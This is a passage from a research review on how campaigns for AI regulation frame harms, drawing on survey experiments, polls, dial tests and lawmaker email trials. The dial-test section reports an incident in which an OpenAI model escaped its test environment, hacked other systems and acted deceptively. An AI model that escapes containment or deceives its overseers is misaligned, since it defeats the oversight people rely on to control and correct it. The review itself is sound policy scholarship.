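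Companies harmed by AI do not necessarily get the sympathy that workers displaced by automation lack. In *Artificial Intelligence May Let Firms Struggle or Thrive*, Heinrich, Archer and Witko designed two linked survey experiments on an economy in which AI ruins some firms and enriches others, though the enriched firms may still lay people off. According to the paper's full title, the fate of workers shapes views on policy. Opponents of regulation usually name small firms as the harmed group, so their argument may be more effective when it mentions the people a start-up employs.

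### Graduates get less sympathy

When campaigners name an occupation, the audience also forms an idea of the people in it. *Welfare State Deservingness in the Era of Mass Higher Education* (Diessner, Durazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested one part of that idea, education, in a survey of 3,916 Americans in October 2024. In a conjoint experiment, respondents compared pairs of hypothetical, recently unemployed workers whose age, gender, education and parents' social class varied at random. They chose which worker in each pair should receive greater income assistance from the government. All the workers had previously earned about $60,000 a year, so respondents could not assume that graduates had earned more.

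Respondents chose which of two workers to help, and a college degree reduced a worker's chance of being chosen by 10 percentage points, to roughly 45 per cent against 55 per cent for non-graduates. The gap was more than twice as large among respondents who strongly believed that graduates find new jobs more easily. Respondents with degrees also preferred to help the worker without one, so the gap did not arise simply because each group favoured its own.

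Diessner and colleagues also showed half the sample a text about earlier technology, such as computers and smartphones, which had benefited graduates and hurt other workers. This widened the gap by a further 2.6 points. They left AI out of the text because economists have not agreed on whom it will hurt. They raise the possibility that the public may start to see graduates as needing help if AI replaces them first. Their results describe a public that still thought technology favoured the educated.

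On this evidence, drivers should attract more sympathy than teachers, who usually have degrees, when the remedy is income support. This may not hold for regulation, because people may think a teacher can look after herself financially and still not want a machine to teach their children. Social class also mattered considerably more than education. A worker with upper-class parents was about 40 points less likely to be chosen than one with lower-class parents. An organisation of illustrators could therefore choose a spokesperson whose background is likely to attract sympathy, even if many of its members went to college.

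The Spanish and American results suggest that people pay more attention to who has lost a job than to how it happened. The comparison is loose because the studies took place in different countries and offered different kinds of help. If people do respond this way, campaigners should spend less effort explaining that AI caused the layoffs and more describing the people who lost their jobs.

### Jobs people would keep from machines

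Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked which jobs people would allow AI to do. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises their October 2025 working paper, which covers 940 occupations. *Morally Repugnant AI?*, a slide presentation by Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026), describes the method in more detail. Each of 2,357 American adults rated ten randomly chosen occupations after reading an official description of each. They first said whether AI with its current abilities should fully automate each job's core tasks. They then answered again, imagining an AI that did the job better than people and much more cheaply.

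At current abilities, a majority of raters supported automation in 30 per cent of the occupations. With the better and cheaper AI, the proportion rose to 58 per cent. Much of the resistance therefore depended on doubts about performance. An occupation that defends itself by pointing to AI's mistakes may find that the argument works this year but fails when a better model comes out. An alliance that relies on this argument could then lose public support even if none of its members change their minds.

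Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the belief that using AI for a job is wrong however well it performs. Respondents rated seven statements about each occupation on a scale from 1 to 7, including one about feeling betrayed on discovering that the job involved AI. They classed an occupation as morally repugnant to automate only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval around its average rating lay above the midpoint of 4. About 12 per cent of occupations, a little over 110, met this criterion.

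The totals are more reliable than the position of any one job. The 23,570 ratings average about 25 per occupation, so the average for a single occupation is fairly uncertain, and some occupations just below the line may belong above it. The confidence interval for the 58 per cent figure runs only from about 55 to 62.

Clergy, childcare workers and therapists were among the protected occupations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, such jobs tend to involve caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking or spiritual leadership. By contrast, respondents were content to see AI assist or replace clerks and data entry keyers. The public was ready for more automation of cashiers' and conveyor operators' jobs than AI could yet provide.

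Judging by these characteristics, teachers of young children have a good claim to protection, since they look after pupils and spend the day speaking in front of them. Drivers have little in common with clergy or therapists, and much of their work resembles the conveyor operator's. Artists are hard to place. These are inferences, not ratings, and concern about safety could make people more protective of drivers than the comparison with conveyor operators suggests.

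A whole occupation may be too broad a category. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they gave to generative AI and why. One academic was happy to get the key points for a lecture from AI but would not let it write the whole lecture. A marketing professional accepted using AI to extend an existing promotional image but thought that using it to make an entire show poster took away "the integrity of art itself". People with such views might support a rule against replacing teachers but oppose one that prevented teachers from using AI to prepare classes. If a campaign names an occupation but not a task, its supporters have to guess which kind of rule it is proposing.

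Others object to AI on more general grounds. Across two studies, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that most participants did not oppose using AI, but that most of those who did would keep their view even if AI proved beneficial. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), which quotes the researchers, lists the four uses tested as art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Attitudes to all four reflected a single underlying factor, so a person who objected to AI art was also likely to object to AI companions.

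This is the most encouraging result here for anyone trying to unite narrow causes. Campaigns for illustrators and for teenagers who use companion chatbots probably appeal to many of the same people, even though they name different victims. These people may also be less responsive to arguments about the cost of regulation, because they have already said that benefits would not change their minds. But they are a minority, and a bill usually needs votes from legislators who represent everyone else.

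### From sympathy to alliance

None of these experiments measured whether organisations form alliances. Respondents can approve of a rule for translators without offering to spend money, share a mailing list or give up a demand. A teachers' union leader might sympathise with illustrators but decline to sign their letter because the union has its own bill to pass that month. To study alliances experimentally, researchers would have to approach organisations. For example, they could send some randomly chosen unions and charities a joint letter that names a single trade, send others a version that names all workers, and compare how many sign each version.

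Existing experiments offer some hints about which allies would be reliable. *Luddite or technophile?*, an online survey experiment in Britain and Sweden, found that people wanted compensation for job losses and restrictions on automation when they were worried about automation, or when they worked in exposed occupations and thought that labour market protection was weak. This was especially true in Britain, where protection is weaker. Telling people that the benefits of technology would be widely shared made them more willing to speed it up, but mainly if their own jobs were relatively safe. Such a promise could therefore draw sympathisers in secure jobs out of a coalition with threatened workers, who would have little reason to leave.

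A literature summary in *AI labor politics* notes that neither robots nor AI have so far produced much of a backlash in such research, and that nobody knows whether information about AI leads to electoral or policy changes. Experiments with individuals may also miss the role of organisations. Golin and Rauh's respondents reconsidered their politics after being told about the risk to their occupation, and in ordinary life people often hear about such risks from a union or professional association. Naming an occupation may therefore matter less for persuading the general public than for persuading the people in it to organise.

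Members who organise may not agree on what to ask for. Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and asked workers how large a guaranteed income they would need to leave their jobs. Most would leave for their current salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120 per cent of it. Only 26 per cent of workers valued their jobs mainly for the pay and benefits. The others cared more about purpose, company or status. These attitudes varied little by income or between white-collar and blue-collar workers, so compensation would be more likely to divide the members of each trade than to divide one trade from another. If a government or a developer paid displaced illustrators generously, some would be satisfied, but others would still want to draw for a living.

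## Messages about communities, society and humanity

Naming a single occupation seems to move opinion only a little. In Heinrich and Witko's survey, even texts about the reader's own kind of work had a modest effect on average. Campaigners might therefore want to name more victims, or more sympathetic ones. Researchers and advocacy groups have tested messages about harm to poor and minority communities, the climate, the nation and humanity. The results are hard to compare with those of the occupation experiments, because a message about a bigger group usually describes a different harm too.

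### The communities that bear most of the harm

The most detailed tests are in FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for advocates with a separate methods supplement. The institute, an American non-profit think tank, surveyed 7,867 US adults in three waves, the first in July 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the last in March 2023. In each wave, most respondents read a short text, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then answered questions about bias in AI and policies to control it.

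Comparing two texts from the third wave comes close to testing the effect of naming the victims. The first explains that AI finds patterns in data, filters spam and recommends films, and that "we need to be sure it isn't used to cause harm", without saying who might be harmed. The second adds a paragraph to the same text saying that biased data produce biased results and that Black, Brown and low-income communities feel most of the harm. These communities are far larger than any occupation but are still only part of the public.

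The added paragraph names the victims, but it also explains how the harm comes about and makes the text longer. If the longer text had won more support, it would be unclear which change was responsible. The institute also compared each text only with the control group and published no separate result for either of these two texts. The second wave can't isolate the effect of naming the victims either, because all twelve of its texts named the same communities.

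The published graphs show that several texts changed what people understood. Respondents who read about biased data were more likely than the control group to agree that biased AI causes harm. The largest shift in any graph was 7.24 per cent. Some of the change may be simple recall, since a person who has just read that biased AI mostly hurts Black communities will easily agree that it hurts people of colour.

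Two other texts compared AI to an echo without naming any community. One said that AI echoes the biases of society, and the other that it echoes the interests of the powerful, who have a lot of control while "the rest of us have very little". Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm rose by 1.75 per cent with the first text and by 6.50 per cent with the second. Stone's theory of causal stories would predict this, since blaming the powerful makes the harm seem less like a side effect and more like a wrong. The second text described a very broad harmed group, "the rest of us", but it also gave that group an opponent.

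There is much less evidence on policy. Respondents in the second wave rated ten proposals, including a right to sue companies whose AI products cause harm and more money for the Federal Trade Commission to enforce bans on racially biased AI. Yet all four graphs show understanding rather than support for a policy, and none separates Republicans from Democrats, although the institute recorded party in every wave. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit for campaigners, claims that talking about power increases support for regulation, but it gives no figures. The texts may have taught people about bias without changing what they wanted the government to do, or the institute may have had other reasons to leave the policy results out. Until it publishes them, the tests provide no evidence about whether the texts win votes.

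### The climate and the nation

A message about a broad harm can also leave people out altogether. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), 2,142 Americans each read a positive text about AI and the environment, a negative one or nothing. The negative text warned that if Google built AI into every search, the searches would use as much electricity each year as Ireland. The positive text said that AI could help cut energy use in buildings.

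On a scale from −100 to +100, the negative text lowered people's view of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points. It raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4 points, from a control average of about 42. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted a rise and tested only for a rise, which gave a p-value of 0.027. Testing for a change in either direction would have given about 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The positive text lowered support by 4.2 points, which was not quite significant. Nobody read both texts, but if the effects added up, reading both would raise support by about one point.

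The negative text also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, by 10.5 points. Its effects on how they saw their own lives and work were about half as large, and disappeared when the analysis left out background variables such as age and earlier use of AI. Ladreit's respondents reacted similarly, worrying about American jobs but not their own. A message about one broad harm can apparently make people more pessimistic about AI in general without persuading them that they will suffer personally.

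Messages can also present the nation as the victim, which appeals more to Republicans than to Democrats. In a June 2026 poll, described below, 65 per cent of Republicans and 56 per cent of Democrats supported national-security testing of the most capable models, while 72 per cent of each party supported mandatory safety testing before release. The two questions described slightly different policies, so the wording may not explain all of the difference in results.

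Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, mostly in Republican-leaning states. Statements that AI is undermining the country's ideals had the highest net agreement of any tested. A quotation from the investor Marc Andreessen, which called developing AI a moral obligation to ourselves and our children, split voters 32 to 31. Both messages appealed to everyone, but only the criticism of AI won a large majority. However, it is easy to agree with a statement in a survey, and without a control group we can't tell whether reading it changed anyone's mind about a law.

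### Reassurance or alarm

Campaigners who speak for humanity get contradictory advice. The FrameWorks Institute wants people to worry less about AI taking over, so it recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data and adding that it isn't aware or conscious as people are. Some participants in its focus groups and interviews had argued that AI could one day take over human societies. Hearing that AI isn't conscious seemed to reassure them, and they began to talk about it as something people can control. The institute's toolkit also warns against leading with stories of AI as an unstoppable force.

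AI safety advocates want to convey almost the opposite, that people might lose control of an advanced system. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers a method for doing so. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to record how they feel about a message while they listen to it. Engagious ran two rounds in July and August 2026 with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

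The first script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to persuade people to take catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a recent incident, named after the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like fearmongering now seemed plausible to both liberals and conservatives.

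The incident harmed a few organisations, but people drew conclusions from it about everyone. This fits the pattern Keck and Sikkink describe, since the story had an identifiable victim and a short chain of causes. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, admitting that the subject sounds like science fiction and replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. There was no control group, so the incident may explain only part of the effect, and it may become less shocking as more people hear about it.

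The participants also supported six policies, including government tests, incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce the rules, but members of a coalition could still agree on a testing law while giving their own audiences different reasons for it.

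A larger American study gives reason to doubt that messages should start with harm to humanity. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 people in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did worse. Existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction, came last.

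Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work for a foundation that tries to raise public concern about AI, suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to things they can relate to their own lives. They admit that they inferred these explanations from research on other subjects. They recommend campaigning first on present harms and using the resulting pressure to obtain general measures such as testing, audits and liability, though they concede that such a campaign could achieve nothing beyond age limits for chatbots.

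The most successful themes in the ranking are more alike in how easy they are to imagine than in how many people they put at risk. Children are a narrow group, but jobs concern everybody who works, and weapons of mass destruction threaten far more people than either, so the ranking doesn't show that narrow frames work best. Because the method made people choose between messages, a low score means only that they preferred others. It doesn't show that a message about extinction would fail to raise support for a particular law, or that it would lower it. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms and found little sign that it does.

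FrameWorks Institute and Engagious both offer campaigners messages that blame companies. FrameWorks Institute blames those that control data and design, and in its script, Engagious says companies have failed to take safety seriously. A civil rights group and a safety organisation could hardly combine the two accounts of what AI is in one message, but they might agree to hold companies responsible for it.

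### Making a general danger personal

If people respond to what they can imagine happening to themselves, a campaign could still talk about harm to a large group while helping each person picture how it could affect them. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that helps people imagine themselves affected by a policy risk. Participants answer questions about their lives, then an AI model writes the opening of a story in which the risk affects them and suggests phrases as they continue it.

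Ashkinaze and colleagues ran one experiment on science funding with 1,007 people and another on satellite cybersecurity with 894. In the science funding scenario, cuts to training grants made the participant wait 14 months for a medical specialist. In the cybersecurity scenario, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted everyday life. One comparison group read an expert's story on the same subject, and another used the system to write about something unrelated. Neither experiment was about AI regulation.

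In both experiments, personalised writing made the risk feel closer than the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. It also raised support for satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the expert's story, but it raised support for science funding by only 0.16, and support for science funding did not differ significantly from that after unrelated writing. Making a problem feel closer evidently doesn't always change what people want done about it. The effects tended to be larger among participants who knew little about the subject, and in the science experiment attitudes hardly changed among those who knew more.

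AI could resemble either subject. Most people have heard a good deal about it, which suggests small effects, but few know much about audits or incident reports. The technique is also slow, since participants in the science experiment spent about six minutes writing. A trade union might have time for that at a workshop, but a television advertisement is too short.

### When most people already agree

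Public support for regulating AI is already high, which limits how much any favourable message can raise it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. When asked whether AI requires regulation, respondents averaged 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the lowest national average was 4.77, in India.

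Support was higher among older, better educated and richer people and among those who saw AI as risky. Occupation made no significant difference, which Lundgren and Tallberg take as a sign that worry about jobs is widely shared across occupations. However, they sorted jobs into a few broad categories, so a bus driver and a factory worker would probably have counted as the same. The data therefore can't show that drivers in particular resemble everyone else.

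They also asked people to choose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. In all three fields, respondents preferred protecting people's safety to promoting innovation, and proposals that put safety first were about 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen. The preference was much the same in each field, although different people are at risk. Respondents favoured government over technology companies as the authority in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference in the workplace. A union may therefore find that the public shares its worry about safety but not its wish for a government regulator.

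In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely US voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). The institute is an advocacy group, and it wrote the questions and ran the survey itself.

| What respondents considered | For oversight (%) | Against, or for the alternative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78 | 8 |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71 | 13 |
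| A focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69 | 19 |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68 | 20 |
| Required or voluntary review | 65 | 22 |
| A formal review process before release | 65 | 19 |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62 | 24 |
| National-security testing by the federal government | 59 | 23 |

The institute calls these framings, but they differ in the policy, the alternative offered and the form of the question. No two differ only in who is at risk, so the 19-point range doesn't show how much naming a different victim could change responses. At most, it shows that a majority holds across many changes of wording, in a poll by an organisation that wanted to find a majority.

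When 78 per cent already favour a rule, a supportive message can add at most 22 points, while a hostile one could in principle remove 78. This may partly explain why Kuo and Gallego found that arguments about cost changed support more than arguments about protection. In the United States, though, support has withstood at least some hostile arguments. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that registered voters in February 2026 consistently chose rules even at the risk of losing America's lead. When Engagious tested an optimistic script against regulation, participants didn't believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy.

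The alternatives a poll offers can affect answers more than its description of the harm. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between a local data centre with no AI rules and no data centre, 57 per cent chose the ban. When the data centre came with rules on safety, transparency and worker retraining, support for the ban fell to 38 per cent. Results also look less dramatic when polls allow a neutral answer. In a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 per cent opposed new data centres in their area, 21 per cent supported them and 30 per cent were neutral.

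High support also hides differences in strength. The AI Policy Institute calls the gap between the parties negligible, with 82 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans preferring standards to no regulation. Verasight asked how much regulation people wanted and found that Democrats wanted considerably more. Both findings can be right, because two people may favour a rule while only one of them would base their vote on it. Trippenbach and colleagues note that people rank AI well below problems such as war and unemployment, even though large majorities want rules. A frame that leaves support at 70 per cent might still persuade more of those supporters to care about the issue, but most of these studies didn't measure how much priority people gave it.

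### The comparison nobody seems to have made

To test whether a narrow or broad frame works better, researchers would have to keep the policy the same and change only the harmed group, from one occupation to everyone. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to do this. Trippenbach and colleagues ranked messages without attaching them to a policy. Brodeur and colleagues kept the policy the same but varied whether the news was good or bad. In the FrameWorks Institute's third wave, the text that named communities also explained bias.

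A survey that varies who is harmed needs a harm that makes sense for every group. Losing work is a plausible harm for illustrators and perhaps all workers, but not for pensioners. Use without consent would fit better, since AI developers can take an illustrator's drawings, a journalist's articles or anyone's posts. All respondents could read the same proposal, that developers must tell people on request whether their material trained a model. They would also read one of four versions of a sentence saying whose material developers have used: that of illustrators, everyone in the creative trades, all workers or everyone in the country. Half the respondents should also read an argument about the proposal's cost, because campaigns usually face opposing arguments.

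Such a study would need to be large. If about 70 per cent of readers support the proposal and the true difference between two versions is three points, each version needs roughly 3,600 readers for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Four versions would take more than 14,000 people, about as many as Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed in seven countries. The FrameWorks Institute's third wave had about 225 readers per text, if it divided respondents evenly, which was enough to reliably detect only differences of at least 11 or 12 points on a yes-or-no question.

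## Whether frames last and move people to act

A coalition that wants a law has to keep its supporters through months of hearings, amendments and opposition campaigning, and eventually get them to act. Most survey experiments on AI can't test whether a frame helps with either. Political scientists working on other subjects have studied how framing effects change when opponents reply and as time passes. A few researchers have measured what citizens and lawmakers do after reading about AI.

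### When the other side replies

The best-known experiments on competing frames are by Dennis Chong and James Druckman. For "Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies" (2007), they asked people about a plan to limit urban growth. Participants read arguments for the plan, against it or both, and the researchers varied how often an argument appeared. A separate group had already rated how convincing each argument was. They found protecting open space a strong argument for the plan and its economic cost a strong argument against it. They found claims about building communities and about voters' competence to decide weak.

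A strong argument changed opinions when nobody answered it. When participants read strong arguments on both sides, the effects roughly cancelled out. Repeating a weak argument did little, and pairing it with a strong opposing one could push participants away from the position it supported.

That last result suggests a risk for broad coalitions. Each organisation that joins tends to bring its own argument, so a letter from thirty groups may contain several weak ones. Opponents of AI regulation already have a strong argument in cost, which outweighed the protection of workers in Kuo and Gallego's survey.

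Later research also found that competition between frames shrinks their effects. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but only small ones in the more realistic studies where frames competed. Effects on behaviour were negligible.

### How quickly opinions drift back

In "Dynamic Public Opinion" (2010), Chong and Druckman compared competing messages received together with messages received days or weeks apart. Messages received together neutralised one another. When time passed between them, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who thought carefully about the information had more stable attitudes and gave more weight to what they had read first.

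The side that speaks last has an advantage with the general public. A campaign that tells voters in March about harm to illustrators may have little effect on an August vote if its opponents advertise in July. The staff and active members of a union or charity probably think more carefully about the issue than the general public does, which is one reason an organisation can stay in a coalition after the public mood has changed.

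Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamic Persuasion* that a short article or video clip could influence people for up to a week. They also wanted to know whether the effects of repeated exposure add up, but concluded that a reliable test would need an unrealistic number of respondents.

*Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* reports a study that questioned 2,588 people five times about climate change. Some participants received one message and others received three. Three messages were no more persuasive initially, but after one week 83 per cent of their effect remained, compared with 32 per cent for a single message. By eight weeks the advantage of repetition had disappeared, and only 6 to 8 per cent of participants remained persuaded. By comparison, AB 412, the California copyright bill, was before the legislature for more than a year.

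Some effects do last. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* cites an experiment by Tewksbury and colleagues on hog farm regulation. People who read a news story favourable to regulation were 24.1 percentage points more supportive than people who read an unfavourable one, and three weeks later the gap was 25.2 points. To explain why some effects last longer than others, Coppock, the review's author, proposed that a message should have a fleeting effect if it only reminds people of a familiar consideration and a longer-lasting one if it tells them something new.

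If he is right, how much the audience already knows about a harm may matter more than the size of the harmed group. Most people have heard that AI may take jobs, so the effect of another warning about drivers' jobs would fade. Engagious told its dial-test groups about the Hugging Face incident, which was news to most of them and might stay with them longer. Engagious did not question the participants again, so nobody knows whether it did.

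### Saying yes and signing

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether messages about AI make citizens act, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. A control group of 3,304 read no message. The others read a three-paragraph statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, and could not continue until they answered questions about it correctly.

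In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and promised some promotion of the technology and some protection for workers. The pessimistic statement used a broad frame, in this report's terms, because it referred to workers in general rather than a particular trade.

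Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene. They could also choose one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the three statements, or refuse them all. The survey ended with a link to the petition they had chosen.

| Statement | Change in demand for intervention (points) | Change in willingness to sign any petition (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
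| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 (not significant) |

In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent were willing to sign. The pessimistic statement changed what people wanted considerably more than most messages about AI do, but had no detectable effect on their willingness to sign. The margin of error allows for an increase of at most about three percentage points in that willingness.

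People who read that AI would destroy jobs were more likely to want politicians to act, but hardly more likely than readers of the optimistic statement to support regulation, redistribution or education. All three statements slightly raised support for these policies, by similar amounts. The exception was a tax on robots, which readers of the pessimistic statement favored more than readers of the optimistic one did.

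Almost 43 per cent of the sample said they would sign, but only about 3 per cent did, roughly one in fourteen of those who had said they would. If the same ratio held for people put off by the balanced statement, a 3.5-point fall in willingness would mean about 24 fewer signatures per 10,000 readers. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so they could measure the messages' effect on willingness to sign but not on actual signing.

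The people who signed were fairly moderate. The balanced petition received 52 per cent of the signatures, the pessimistic one 36 per cent and the optimistic one 12 per cent. Among people in the control group who only said they would sign, the pessimistic petition was slightly more popular than the balanced one.

The effects on policy preferences did not last either. About two months later, 2,991 respondents took a second survey, and the groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government happened between the two surveys and may have masked any remaining effect.

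### Why the messages did not mobilise

Battiston and colleagues think that AI differs from the issues that usually divide voters. Each statement mostly moved people who had started with the opposite view, so reading about AI brought opinions closer together. Parties have little reason to campaign on an issue that doesn't set their supporters against the other side's. Politicians also cannot tell who will win or lose from AI in the long run, so it is hard to know whom to address. On this reading, party leaders who rarely mention AI are behaving sensibly, even though many citizens want them to act.

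The petition figures allow a different explanation, at least for the fall in willingness. People who have just heard that AI will create jobs have less reason to petition anyone, and the optimistic statement did reduce support for the pessimistic petition by 2.3 points. The balanced statement mainly reduced support for the optimistic petition, by 3.4 points, and had no significant effect on the pessimistic one. So the statements that lowered willingness may have done so because they contained reassurance or doubt, rather than because a politician had raised the subject, and a campaign for regulation would use neither statement.

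The pessimistic statement may have failed because it was too general. It came from an invented politician and named no company or particular group of workers. Battiston and colleagues mention an experiment by Anelli and colleagues in which workers watched videos of language models doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. A union could show its members similar videos and then ask them to sign, and members might respond differently to a request from an organisation they know.

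Among the 2,664 respondents over 65, the pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign by 6.7 points and support for the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points. The second effect is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the researchers examined many subgroups. Most people that age are retired and have no job to lose. Their response therefore looks like sociotropic concern, and suggests that a broad message about workers can recruit people who aren't workers.

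Olson would have explained the general result more simply. Learning that AI will harm workers doesn't make a person's signature any more likely to change the law. Some newer experiments address this problem directly. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), participants talked with an AI model about one of eight political issues, each linked to a real British petition and the organisation behind it. Conversations in the first study averaged about five turns. In the second, the model's strategies included arousing moral outrage at an injustice and giving evidence that individual actions produce measurable results.

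As the title indicates, such conversations can move people to act. They are also closer than a printed statement to what a good canvasser does, because the participant can raise an objection and get an answer. If believing that signing works turns out to matter as much as sympathy, whether a campaign names illustrators or all workers may matter less than campaigners think.

### What lawmakers open and click

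Legislators are a much smaller audience, and their attention matters more to a coalition than that of most citizens. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested how to get their attention. As they describe in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), they worked with a non-partisan think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators.

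The email had six versions, which combined three kinds of content with two frames, technological competition and ethics. Each legislator received a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, background on the think tank. One story was about growing rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Schiff and Schiff then tracked who clicked on the material and who registered for or attended a webinar in December 2021.

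*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that, compared with the control email, expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent, a difference too small to show that stories work better. In both parties, legislators responded equally to the ethical and economic frames.

These are relative increases, which can sound larger than they are. If, hypothetically, 5 per cent of the control group engaged, then 6.4 per cent would have engaged with expert information and 6.7 per cent with a story. With about 2,400 offices in each group, the difference between a story and expert information would be about seven offices. The emails went to offices, so assistants may have made some of the clicks.

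Still, the experiment comes close to comparing how lawmakers respond to narrow and broad harms. The story about Williams had a single victim and an identifiable wrong, while the story about China concerned the whole nation, and the two attracted equal interest. But the harms also differed in kind, and clicking a link doesn't commit a lawmaker to supporting a bill. The interest also came disproportionately from states that had not yet legislated on AI, and there are far fewer of those now.

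Work on other subjects suggests that stories can still help. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomised trials that compared emails about substance use with and without a personal story. Each trial involved between 5,946 and 11,212 emails to federal and state policymakers. The researchers had already identified the recipients as champions of the issue, so the trials show how to hold the attention of friendly legislators but provide little evidence on how to win over hostile ones.

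Public discussion may also influence lawmakers. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, studied the economic, geopolitical and ethical frames in American debate about AI. He found that the public influenced policymakers only when it discussed the economic side, and that public discussion of ethics had no special effect on how much attention policymakers gave to ethics. This is a problem for coalitions whose main complaint is discrimination or surveillance, though they can try to present these as economic harms, for example when someone loses a job because of biased software.

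### Events and parties

Lawmakers' opinions have changed a great deal since those emails, probably not because of anyone's choice of frame. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent overall, from 43 to 68 among Republicans and from 75 to 84 among Democrats. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out causes other than its release, but few messages in survey experiments shift opinion by anywhere near 18 points, and most effects that large soon fade.

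The same officials largely agreed across party lines about what AI would do but disagreed about remedies, with Democrats more willing to support regulation, higher corporate taxes and a stronger safety net. A coalition might therefore convince Republican officials that AI will hurt some group without winning their votes for a bill to regulate it. Across the two surveys, 52 per cent of officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, which may explain why fact sheets did as well as stories in the email experiment.

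The choice of harmed group can also determine which party sees a bill as its own. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators they emailed responded, so the survey is a modest guide to what the rest thought. They found that AI had no settled place in politics between 2019 and 2022, so sponsors could choose which existing policy field to attach a bill to, a practice they call "subsystem shopping". For example, a bill about algorithms in insurance pricing could avoid the party loyalties that a bill about policing would arouse.

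Academic signatories whom both parties trusted helped keep support bipartisan, while signatures from civil rights groups or technology executives could provoke opposition from one party. A coalition may therefore lose votes by adding an organisation that legislators associate with one party.

The opportunity has since narrowed, as lobbying has become better coordinated and legislators have moved from setting up study groups to debating binding rules. Naming an illustrator or a driver in a bill about AI was once fairly neutral. Legislators who hear about either now are more likely to think first of copyright or trade unions, and to already know which side they are on.

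## Earlier campaigns over new technology

This section compares four varied American disputes over new technology: the musicians' fight against recorded music from 1929, California's battle over app drivers from 2019, the defeat of two internet piracy bills in January 2012, and the movement for a right to repair. For each, it describes whom campaigners named as harmed, who joined them, what they won, and who was still working together in the next contest.

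### Musicians against recorded music

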